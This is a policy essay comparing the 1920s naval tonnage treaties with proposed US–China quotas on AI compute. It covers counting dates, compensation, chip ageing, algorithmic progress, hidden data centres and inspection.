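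The 1921 count left out shipyards, and China would have a strong reason to want chip factories left out too. But over the next few years, chip sales to China could matter more than its own production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s would give China an amount of compute that it could not produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

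### The rush before the count

If governments announce that they will count chips on a future date, each has a reason to get more before then. Suppose governments A and B agree to count only the chips installed six months from now. Each can wait, or take delivery of everything it has on order before then.

| | B waits | B takes delivery |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10:1 | 3.3:1 |
| **A takes delivery** | 16:1 | 5.3:1 |

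Each country improves its share by taking delivery of its orders, whatever the other does. If both do so, the ratio is 5.3:1, the same as if orders had received full credit. A would then have gained nothing by insisting on counting only installed chips, and the two countries would have 190 units to cap instead of 110.

Hughes limited this problem by keeping his lists of ships secret until he read them out on the first day of the conference, so no navy could prepare for the count. He also called for building to stop at once. More work on the ships he had listed for scrapping would waste money if the other powers accepted the plan.

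The halt in construction was not total, since the United States went on to finish the *West Virginia*. The *Mutsu* is the best example of a successful rush to finish a ship. Japan had it in service by early December and kept it.

Chips would allow a much faster rush. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, or roughly 10 per cent a month. At that rate it would grow by almost half in four months, the time between Harding's invitations and the opening of the Washington conference.

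A rush to buy chips before the counting date could add only a limited number, because companies are already buying AI chips about as fast as factories can make them, and a new factory takes years to build. So a counting date would change who got the chips more than how many there were. The United States would have the advantage, since it could refuse export licences for China and ask Nvidia to serve American customers first. Chinese companies would then have more reason to smuggle or rent chips.

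Governments can still act quickly. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* records that American chip controls took effect on 2 December 2024, three days before their official publication, although some of the rules did not require compliance until the end of the month. The government released the November 2026 controls three days before they were due to take effect, but gave existing data centres 90 days to obtain licences.

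These were orders from one government to exporters. A compute freeze would need at least two governments to stop deliveries on the same day, and they could hardly negotiate that without companies suspecting it. Hughes could surprise Britain and Japan because he did not need their consent to announce an offer. An American president could do the same by suspending deliveries to American data centres and inviting China to follow. This would be expensive because the chips belong to companies that expect to earn money from them, whereas the unfinished battleships belonged to governments that were struggling to pay for them.

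Counting chips as of a past date seems more promising, because nobody can add to their past holdings. Epoch AI has shown that sales records allow a reasonable estimate of legal holdings for each quarter. The past count would set only the shares. A ceiling based on it would be far too low, since at recent growth rates the world had less than a third as much compute a year earlier.

The United States and China would also disagree about which date to use. The United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024 and about 72 per cent in 2025, so it would want a recent date. China would want an earlier one because its share of ownership has fallen, much as the French navy asked in 1921 to negotiate from its pre-war strength. Using a past date would not resolve how many smuggled chips China had, since estimates for the end of 2025 still differ more than fivefold.

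## Lessons that carry over to compute quotas

If an agreement divided compute according to existing holdings, China's quota would be a much smaller fraction of the American quota than Japan's three-fifths, by every count from 2026. Japan's experience is therefore useful evidence of what a weaker party might want in return for accepting a smaller quota, and of why it might later leave the agreement.

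### Compensation for an unequal quota

Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American tonnage partly because the United States agreed, in Article XIX, not to build up its bases in the western Pacific. China would presumably want something of similar value, and relief from American export controls is the obvious offer.

The difficulty with offering China access to American chips is that the United States can withdraw it quickly. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July it allowed the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, as the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* recounts. In December it allowed sales of the much faster H200 for 25 per cent, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Japan, by contrast, could expect plenty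 of warning if the Americans broke the treaty's freeze on Pacific fortifications, because a fleet base at Guam would have taken years to build.

Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing knows Washington could cut off its chip supply at any time, so it will keep subsidising its own chip industry even while the controls are relaxed. At the time, China had not yet approved imports of the H200. FDD adds that Chinese authorities would reportedly limit purchases of some approved chips. China is unlikely to give up much for the right to buy more chips when it is already turning some away.

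China might still need the imports to fill its quota, whereas Japan had shipyards that could build its whole allowance. Suppose China's quota were 3 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies now use. If chips last four years, China would need 750,000 H100-equivalents a year just to replace old ones. CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations) assumes, very generously, that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025. At three-quarters of an H100 each, those equal 600,000 H100s, a fifth less than China would need. The 2 million chips CFR assumes for 2026 would be enough, but that assumption is equally generous. China may therefore need access to foreign chips to use its quota at all, which would make that access less of a reward for accepting one.

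Under a quota, chips that China imports would count towards its limit. This greatly weakens CFR's objection that selling H200s to China could erode the American lead in AI, though the objection is a good one against sales without a treaty.

Guaranteed access to computing services is another possible incentive. Scher and colleagues suggest offering AI infrastructure for permitted uses to countries that join, and Scholefield and colleagues think sharing AI resources could attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in controls, proposes shared access to leading models, possibly at a market price. Shared access could suit a country with no prospect of building such models itself, but it would suit China less, because China would depend on its main rival for the service.

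Article XIX reduced the threat from the American fleet, but neither export relief nor computing services would reduce the threat from the larger American stock of chips. The closest parallel to Article XIX is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, or Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, discussed it in July 2026 in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under the plan, each country would put its new data centres in a third country, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, or give the other a switch that could disable them. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new capacity without attacking its territory.

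Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10 when they sign, and both grow tenfold before the agreement collapses. Without these measures, China would have 100 units against America's 1,000. The measures would return both countries to their original levels, which would keep the ratio at 10:1 but leave China facing a tenth as much American compute.

The United States gave up little under Article XIX, but Plan A would require American companies to put some of their most valuable property within a rival's reach, and China could use a kill switch in a dispute unrelated to AI. By its authors' own estimate, Plan A or something like it has only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

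*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises a cheaper option, a ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines. The ban would leave each country's computing capacity exposed to sabotage, which might deter either country from racing ahead. It would cost companies little because few of them want to build in such places, but China would gain less from it for the same reason.

The need for compensation carries over to compute and is probably stronger there, because China's share would be so much smaller. Export licences alone would be poor compensation. China would have more reason to trust a restriction that the United States could not reverse without months of visible construction.

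### Substitutes for capped chips

The 1922 treaty stopped navies from building battleships but did not limit their total cruiser tonnage, so they put their money into 10,000-ton cruisers. A compute cap would similarly encourage companies to use chips outside its definition. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with US export controls, shows how readily a chip maker can design to a legal limit. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of those controls, by 2025 American officials had come to see running finished models, the H20's main use, as a strategic capability in its own right because newer reasoning systems and AI agents depend on it.

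Small sites are another gap. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the thresholds in several proposals, three of which would require monitoring or a licence for sites above a set processing speed. For each of these three, a table gives the time that a site just below the threshold, running its chips at half their top speed, would take to complete the training runs that the proposal regulates or prohibits.

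| Largest unsupervised site | Regulated run (operations) | Time needed | Prohibited run (operations) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 10^22 | 7 days | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 10^17 operations per second | 10^25 | 6 years | 10^27 | 630 years |
| 10^18 operations per second | 10^25 | 8 months | 10^27 | 63 years |

A single small site therefore could not complete a prohibited run in any useful time, but this protection weakens as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three to give the same protection.

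Companies could also put more effort into running models. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a cap on training that leaves people free to run existing models, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers had already trained catastrophically dangerous models, inspectors would need to monitor even small clusters capable of running them.

A company can switch the same chips from serving customers to research, whereas a navy had no comparable way to turn its cruisers into battleships. One of Kokotajlo's proposals would reserve 80 per cent of a company's compute for customers and 20 per cent for research and development. A company that broke this rule and switched everything to research would have five times as much research compute almost immediately. In the model in economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), research speed rises with the square root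 of the compute devoted to it, so the company's research would go about 2.2 times as fast.

A quota on total holdings would handle this better than a training limit because it counts every chip, regardless of use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a cap on all data-centre compute for a related reason. A country with spare capacity could use its existing AI systems to find better training methods, and use those to build better systems.

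Research on algorithms is the hardest substitute to limit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many of a set of past techniques researchers could still have discovered under various limits on the size of a training run. It concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though strict ones might slow it somewhat. It also predicts that export controls will have little effect on the rate of this progress in rival countries. These results come from past discoveries, and future ones may need larger experiments.

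The Cairo Review points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the American controls. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said that DeepSeek was not a threat but might become a closer competitor with unlimited compute. Anthropic supports the controls, so he had a reason to say this. But if he is right, DeepSeek's better methods only partly made up for its shortage of chips.

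The comparison with cruisers is imperfect because a cruiser did not make a battleship stronger, whereas a better algorithm makes every capped chip more useful. If new methods spread quickly, both countries gain and the effective ratio hardly changes, though both may end up with more dangerous systems than the cap was meant to allow. If one country keeps its methods secret, the ratio can change a great deal. With chips at 10:1 and methods improving threefold a year, as they have recently, a one-year lead for the smaller country would reduce the larger country's effective advantage to 3.3:1.

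Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research itself, although they say this is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Missing one discovery could matter a lot. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

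The naval experience with substitutes applies almost directly to compute. The 1930 treaty closed the gap in cruisers by limiting their tonnage. Chip negotiators could likewise widen their definition to cover chips like the H20, but they could not cap ideas this way because there is no unit for measuring them.

### Domestic acceptance of a compute ratio

The Japanese government won the political fight over the London treaty in 1930, but within four years the navy had forced out most of the officers who had supported it. A compute ratio would need lasting support in both Beijing and Washington.

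China's stated position would make it awkward for China to accept a smaller compute quota than another country's. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, states that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Equal rights need not mean equal numbers of chips, but Katō Kanji also started from Japan's equal rights as a sovereign country, and he came to reject any ratio below 10:10.

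Chinese writers also object to the United States deciding who may have chips. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai criticised a draft American rule that would have sorted buyers into tiers by compute capacity. The rule never took effect, and the centre does not speak for the government, but a treaty that gave China a tenth of the American allowance would invite the same complaint.

In an article about nuclear weapons, Maurer and Maurer argue that public pressure brought the naval powers to Washington in 1921, and that China has no free press or open debate to create such pressure. Beijing is therefore less likely to seek a treaty. The lack of open debate might also make an unpopular treaty easier to sign, because no opposition party could attack it as the Seiyūkai attacked Hamaguchi, but the treaty would then depend heavily on one leader's judgement. Maurer and Maurer also expect China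 to refuse nuclear limits until it has caught up with the United States. If China thinks the same way about compute, it will not agree to a ratio for a long time.

Equal rules would be easier for China to defend. Under Plan A, the two countries face the same ceiling on what their AI systems can do, and they raise it together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the team behind the plan thinks China would accept partly because it is currently behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States would be giving up its lead, which makes a tie hard for Washington to accept.

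A compromise might let the United States and China keep their existing chips and add the same number each year, as France and Italy nearly agreed to do with warships in 1931. In the table's example, the United States starts with 100 units and China with 10, each adds 20 a year, and a quarter of the original stock wears out annually.

| Year | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10:1 |
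| 1 | 95 | 27.5 | 3.5:1 |
| 2 | 90 | 45 | 2:1 |
| 3 | 85 | 62.5 | 1.4:1 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 1:1 |

Old battleships would have preserved some of the French lead for years, but chips wear out so quickly that equal additions would bring the United States and China to parity within four years. Chinese leaders could therefore agree to equal additions without accepting permanent inferiority, while American leaders would be agreeing to give up their lead within one presidential term.

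American policy currently aims to widen the country's lead in compute rather than cap it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a strategy in which export controls restrict China's supply while domestic investment widens the absolute gap. AI Frontiers argues that export rules should keep America's total compute ahead. That proposal and Representative Moolenaar's ten-to-one rule resemble treaty ratios, but they set only a minimum for the American lead, while a ten-to-one treaty would also set a maximum.

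The naval limits saved governments money, but private companies pay for AI chips, so a cap on chips would save taxpayers little and would threaten an investment boom. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that these companies plan to spend about 2 per cent of American GDP on computing clusters in 2026.

Even small concessions to China divide US policymakers. When the administration allowed H20 sales in 2025, Matt Pottinger, an architect of the first Trump administration's China policy, signed an open letter calling the decision "a strategic misstep", according to Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025). A treaty that also limited American chips would face much more opposition and would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

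Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is ready for their proposal, but they think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. That is possible, since Harding wanted a big navy until Congress pushed him into calling a conference.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which is close to how Hughes began. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped, because the rival at first makes about 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes. These figures rest on an assumed scenario, but they suggest that the United States could go first and wait some time for China's answer without losing its lead.

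China and the United States would probably both reject a published ratio today. China would object to being given the smaller number, and the United States would object to any binding limit. Identical rules for both countries would resolve only China's objection.

### Expiry and notice

Japan gave notice in December 1934, just in time to end the Washington treaty on the earliest date its terms allowed. Finke compares how later agreements end to recommend terms for an agreement limiting AI training. The table compares some of those later agreements with the naval treaty.

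| Agreement | Duration | Notice to withdraw | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936, then until two years after a notice | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, later made permanent | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
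| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement | Unlimited, with no withdrawal in the first three years | 1 year | The United States has withdrawn twice |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, plus 2 if the parties agree | 4 months | |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, and the United States still withdrew from it, which is a good reason to doubt that expiry dates matter much. Japan's departure from the Washington Treaty also had more to do with the change of leadership in its navy than with the treaty's expiry date.

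A fixed expiry date lets opponents of an agreement prepare for its end. In 1930, more than six years before the limits ended, Japan's senior officers advised against renewal. Finke expects AI companies to behave similarly. If they were confident that governments would not renew a compute agreement, they could spend its last months preparing to expand, and anyone who wanted it to end would know when to lobby.

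Finke's four months are much shorter than the naval treaty's two years, but chips and data centres are also much quicker to build than battleships. Two years was about two-thirds of the time needed to build a battleship. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and the quickest plan for a one-gigawatt site would take twelve. Four months is therefore between a third and all of the building time.

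The two notice periods have different purposes. The naval powers wanted time to negotiate and adjust before the limits disappeared. Finke is worried that a country outside the agreement will acquire enough chips to catch up, and wants members to be free to respond before it finishes its data centre, which calls for a short notice period. With an escalator clause like the one in the London treaty of 1930, a compute agreement could let members respond quickly to an outsider and still require a year's notice from them.

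Finke's proposal would also make it easier to end the agreement quietly. Japan disliked having to give notice alone. Under Finke's terms, the members would have five years to agree on the conditions for relaxing the limits. If they failed, a two-year extension would require the consent of every member. A dissatisfied country could therefore refuse to agree instead of announcing its withdrawal.

Gan's model suggests that an agreement could fail well before any such date. In it, two countries stop improving their AI systems but keep adding chips, so a country that cheats can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. A follower needs twelve months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 after two years. Once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. This happens after 18.9 months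 in the example, or after 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. Both are well short of Finke's five years. The model's inputs are illustrative, so its dates are not forecasts.

A quota on holdings would remove the growth in compute that drives this result, though better algorithms could have a similar effect to that growth. Unequal quotas would also make an agreement easier to police. In the same model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of twelve, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But unequal quotas would give the weaker country more reason to leave the agreement.

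The naval lesson about expiry applies only partly to compute quotas, because removing the end date would not stop a government from leaving if it wanted to. Negotiators could at least avoid setting a date on which the limits lapse by default, and could review the quotas every year or two so that a country with a grievance could pursue it without withdrawing.

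## Where tonnage ratios fail as a model for AI compute

A ton of battleship represented about as much military power in 1936 as in 1922, so the naval ceilings needed little adjustment. A quota of AI chips would be outdated within a few years unless negotiators kept revising it. Private companies also own most AI chips, and a country with fewer chips may have no protection against a country with more.

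### How quickly chips age

The 1922 treaty let a power replace a capital ship after twenty years, and the 1936 treaty raised the age to 26, according to the text from HM Stationery Office. Chips stay competitive for a much shorter time. Epoch AI took five chip designs, beginning with Nvidia's V100 of 2017, and measured the time from each design's release to the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its day. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. A company that bought a chip a year after its release would get a year less of competitive use.

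Chips can keep working after they leave the frontier, but estimates of how long vary widely. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, gives one to three years, relying partly on an unnamed Google architect. SpaceDaily reports that Nvidia defends an industry estimate of four to six years, and that a Meta study found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent. Goedecke points out that Google says it still runs eight-year-old chips, and that Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. These companies benefit from writing off their equipment slowly, but servers still in use are better evidence than the word of one unnamed architect.

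The naval powers could stop building battleships for ten years and still have their fleets. At Meta's failure rate, only 39 per cent of a stock of chips would still work after ten years without replacements. A compute agreement would therefore have to let factories keep supplying chips from the start.

The replacements would be much faster than the originals. NVIDIA lists its newest chip, Rubin, at 17.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, nearly nine times the speed of the H100 from two generations earlier. Suppose two countries had agreed to hold 5 million and 3 million H100s, the naval ratio of 5:3. The table shows their computing power, in millions of H100-equivalents, after they replace every chip. In the third row, the smaller country can get only Huawei's 910C, which has about three-quarters of an H100's processing power.

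| | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.7:1 |
| Quota in chips, both buy Rubins | 43.8 | 26.3 | 1.7:1 |
| Quota in chips, smaller country buys 910Cs | 43.8 | 2.3 | 19:1 |
| Quota in H100-equivalents | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.7:1 |

Rapid ageing is a good argument against setting quotas by number of chips, but not against quotas in general. A quota in chips would let total compute grow almost ninefold, and it could turn a 5:3 compute ratio into 19:1 without either country breaking the rules. A quota in H100-equivalents avoids both problems. The larger country would fill its quota with about 570,000 Rubins and have to retire the rest of its chips.

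The unit would still need regular review. In 16-bit arithmetic a Rubin is only about four times as fast as an H100, so the same quota would allow 1.25 million of them. The 1922 treaty scheduled a conference on technical changes eight years after it entered into force. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, which would be a 24-fold increase over eight years. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives a slower rate of 36 per cent a year for hardware speed, which would still be a twelvefold increase.

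The growth is also uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. A formula that adjusted quotas by the same percentage every year would therefore often be wrong.

### Better algorithms

Better training methods let a country do more with the same chips, and no measure of hardware captures this. The threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, which found that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how much more a fixed stock of chips could do at each rate.

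| Time for the computation needed to halve | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.3 times | 20 times |
| 8 months | 8 times | 180 times |
| 5 months | 28 times | 4,100 times |

Over the five years that Finke recommends for an agreement, negotiators could not tell whether their cap would allow a 20-fold or a 4,000-fold increase in what the chips could do. Progress under a cap would probably be slower than either figure implies, because developers made the earlier gains while their computing power was growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train the leading language models grows fivefold a year. But Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI even under a limit on training.

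When new methods spread to both countries, the ratio between the countries stays the same. That would have satisfied the naval powers, which mainly wanted to stop outbuilding one another, but many supporters of a compute cap want to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system.

Governments could lower the total each year, but to cancel a threefold improvement, owners would have to switch off two-thirds of their computing power every year. If the true rate of improvement were lower, this would waste useful chips, and if it were higher, the cap would still loosen. A ratio is much better suited to keeping a balance between rivals than to holding AI below a fixed level of ability.

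### Private owners and rented chips

Governments owned the battleships, so they could make promises about their transfer and use. In Article XVIII of the 1922 treaty (printed in Foreign Relations of the United States), each power agreed not to give, sell or otherwise transfer a warship to a foreign navy. Under Article XVII, a power at war could not use warships that its yards were building for another country. A company can rent chips to a foreign customer for an afternoon without transferring them, so a ban like Article XVIII's would not cover the rental.

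Merchant ships are a closer parallel to AI chips than battleships are, because private companies owned them, they earned money, and a navy could arm them in a war. The treaty did not limit their number, and Article XIV only banned preparing them for guns in peacetime, apart from strengthening their decks. That worked tolerably well because a ship needed visible alterations before it could fight. A chip can switch from recommending films to training a military system without any visible alteration. If negotiators exempted commercial chips as the treaty exempted merchant ships, the exemption would cover nearly all AI chips.

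Private ownership also makes a cap expensive. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last three months of 2025. The fifteen unfinished ships that Hughes offered to scrap had cost the American government $330 million, roughly $6 billion in today's money. Retiring a million H100s would destroy chips that cost $26 billion at the 2025 price of about $26,000 each, and the companies that own them would probably demand compensation.

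Governments can regulate property they do not own, as US export controls do by restricting where Nvidia may sell its chips. Commercial ownership also helps inspectors a little, because sales, leases and electricity contracts leave records.

Old chips would need their own rules. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) describes a "value cascade" in which chips first train models, then run them, and finally do other heavy computing. A chip can therefore be competitive at the frontier for only a year or two but still have value after five or six. The 1922 treaty required a power to make a discarded battleship unfit for war within six months and finish scrapping it within eighteen. A chip owner would rather sell an old chip than destroy it, and Fortune expects the black market to keep supplying China's shortfall. A compute agreement would have to either require owners to destroy surplus chips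 or count resold chips against the buyer's quota.

### Can a country with less compute defend itself?

Japan could consider a smaller fleet because an American fleet would lose strength crossing the Pacific. Distance gives much less protection against computing power. A cyberattack run from a data centre in Texas can reach a network in Asia in a fraction of a second, with no loss of computing power on the way.

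A country that is behind has an advantage in catching up because it can imitate approaches that have already worked. It can also train its models on the outputs of better ones (distillation). The Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese researchers as "incredibly inventive" with far less computing power. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models, which anyone can download, six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

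A rough calculation shows how much imitation may be worth. If training computation grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the leading models gain the equivalent of fifteen times as much computation each year. A lag of seven months then corresponds to:

15^(7/12) ≈ 4.9

By this measure China is behind by a factor of about five, although the United States has roughly ten times as much total chip performance. The factor ranges from 3.6 to 6.8, depending on the estimate of algorithmic progress. China may also put a larger share of its chips into its best models, so imitation may not explain the whole difference between the two ratios.

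A lead in compute can also grow, because the country with more compute can run more experiments and use its better AI systems to help with the next round of research. Lawfare considers the race for AI supremacy misguided, but warns that the loser could face an opponent with "unassailable" military dominance.

Under a fixed 10:1 quota, the square-root rule in Gan's model implies that the larger country would improve its methods about 3.2 times as fast as the smaller one. The table shows the ratio between what the two countries' stocks of chips can do, assuming that both countries start with the same methods and that the larger country's methods improve threefold a year.

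| Year | Smaller country works alone | Smaller country copies new methods after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10:1 | 10:1 |
| 1 | 21:1 | 19:1 |
| 2 | 45:1 | 19:1 |
| 4 | 202:1 | 19:1 |

If the smaller country can copy the leader's methods, the gap almost doubles and then stops growing, but if it can't, a quota of one-tenth becomes nearly worthless within four years. Its security therefore depends more on whether it can copy those methods than on a few percentage points of quota. The short lag so far suggests that it can. But the calculation leaves out AI systems that speed up research as they improve, and a leading company could keep its methods and best models to itself.

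Even successful copying is a poor substitute for the distance that would have protected Japan from the first day of a war, because a country would match its rival's present systems only about seven months later. China also has nuclear weapons, which may deter an attack whatever the ratio of chips, but it can't use them to calculate how many chips it needs. Japan's navy could argue for 70 per cent because it had a theory of how a smaller fleet would win. No comparable theory exists for compute, so a country would struggle to know what quota it could safely accept.

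Daley (2026) argues in the defence publication War on the Rocks that the leading country has no incentive to accept monitoring if a large enough lead would give it a decisive and lasting advantage. An agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that its lead will last. In 1921 the United States expected to win a naval building race, but winning would have been expensive and would not have made it safe from Japan in the western Pacific. An American government that expected AI to give it permanent superiority would have much less reason to accept a limit.

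### Hiding a data centre

A battleship took about three years to build, in a yard that foreign naval attachés knew. Data centres can go up much faster, although the four-month record Finke cites is an extreme case. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a build time of about 2.1 years for a site that uses a gigawatt of electricity. The largest known site has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A government would have trouble hiding a project of that size, but it could quickly fill existing buildings with chips or use many smaller sites.

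More efficient chips make a site harder to find by its electricity use. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips, equal to about 350,000 H100s, or less than 290 watts per H100-equivalent. A secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 67 megawatts at the world average and about 29 megawatts with Rubin chips.

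A country could also spread its chips over many small sites. Fortune cites a note from Yardeni Research on "distributed AI", which links unused chips in homes, offices and universities. These networks can be slower than chips in one building, but they can keep working if some machines fail.

Spreading chips across many small sites threatens a limit on training more than it threatens a quota. To exceed a quota of 3 million H100-equivalents by a tenth, a country would have to hide 300,000. That would take 20,000 sites with 15 each, which is just below the limit for unmonitored groups of chips in Scher and colleagues' draft. A secret training run might need only a few thousand chips. Hiding that many would hardly change the ratio between countries, just as a slightly overweight cruiser hardly changed the naval balance.

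### Control of the chip factories

All five naval powers could build battleships at home, so none could stop another by withholding supplies. AI chips come from a much more concentrated industry. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of total computing power and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors into one unit.

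Inspectors at a small number of plants could therefore record most new chips before anyone could hide them. Outsiders can already estimate some of the output. Epoch AI calculates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

If governments started recording new chips now, they would have records for most of the world's compute in two years, even if they never found the older chips, because sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the chips sold in any two years make up 84 per cent of all the computing power sold by the end of that period. If a cap held production steady and chips lasted four years, two years of records would cover half the stock.

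Control over chip production is the best reply to the argument that chips are too easy to hide, but the United States and its partners hold most of that control. After the naval treaty expired at the end of 1936, Japan could build as many ships as it liked in its own yards. A country that depended on imported chips could lose its suppliers if it left an agreement. This would discourage withdrawal, but it would also give China good reason to expand its own factories before signing and to keep their output secret. Inspections would have to cover Chinese factories as well as foreign ones, and outsiders know much less about the Chinese factories.

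### What inspectors would learn

The naval treaty required countries to disclose a ship's displacement and basic dimensions, which gave rivals little information about its armour or gunnery. Checks on how a country uses its chips could reveal far more. Daley explains that inspectors might want to see the chip inventory, the connections between chips, network traffic and the training work itself to check whether a training run stayed below a threshold. They could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company trains its models.

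Removing names and details from the reports might not be enough to keep a laboratory's work secret. A series of totals could still show how often it runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and data on electricity use and hiring. The rival could also store the data until it had better AI to analyse them. Better monitoring can therefore make a country less willing to be inspected.

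Daley compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections. For AI, Daley proposes monitoring that shows whether a country has complied without revealing its other secrets, and that lets the country check what the inspectors collected. Daley concedes that whether this would work against a determined government is still conjecture.

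AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident. It suggests putting inspectors in laboratories and data centres to examine equipment and question employees. Such access would probably make unapproved training very hard to hide, but it is also the kind that worries Daley. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) argues from nuclear verification against planning for the worst case and for starting technical work before an agreement seems politically likely. A government that insisted on detecting every possible violation would ask for access that it would not grant in return.

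Quotas on chip holdings would need less intrusive checks than limits on training, so in this respect the naval model is easier to apply than most current proposals. Inspectors would have to know how many chips a site had and of what type, but not what the chips were doing. A country would still reveal its total capacity, as the naval powers did when they exchanged lists of ships.

The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 have no means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).
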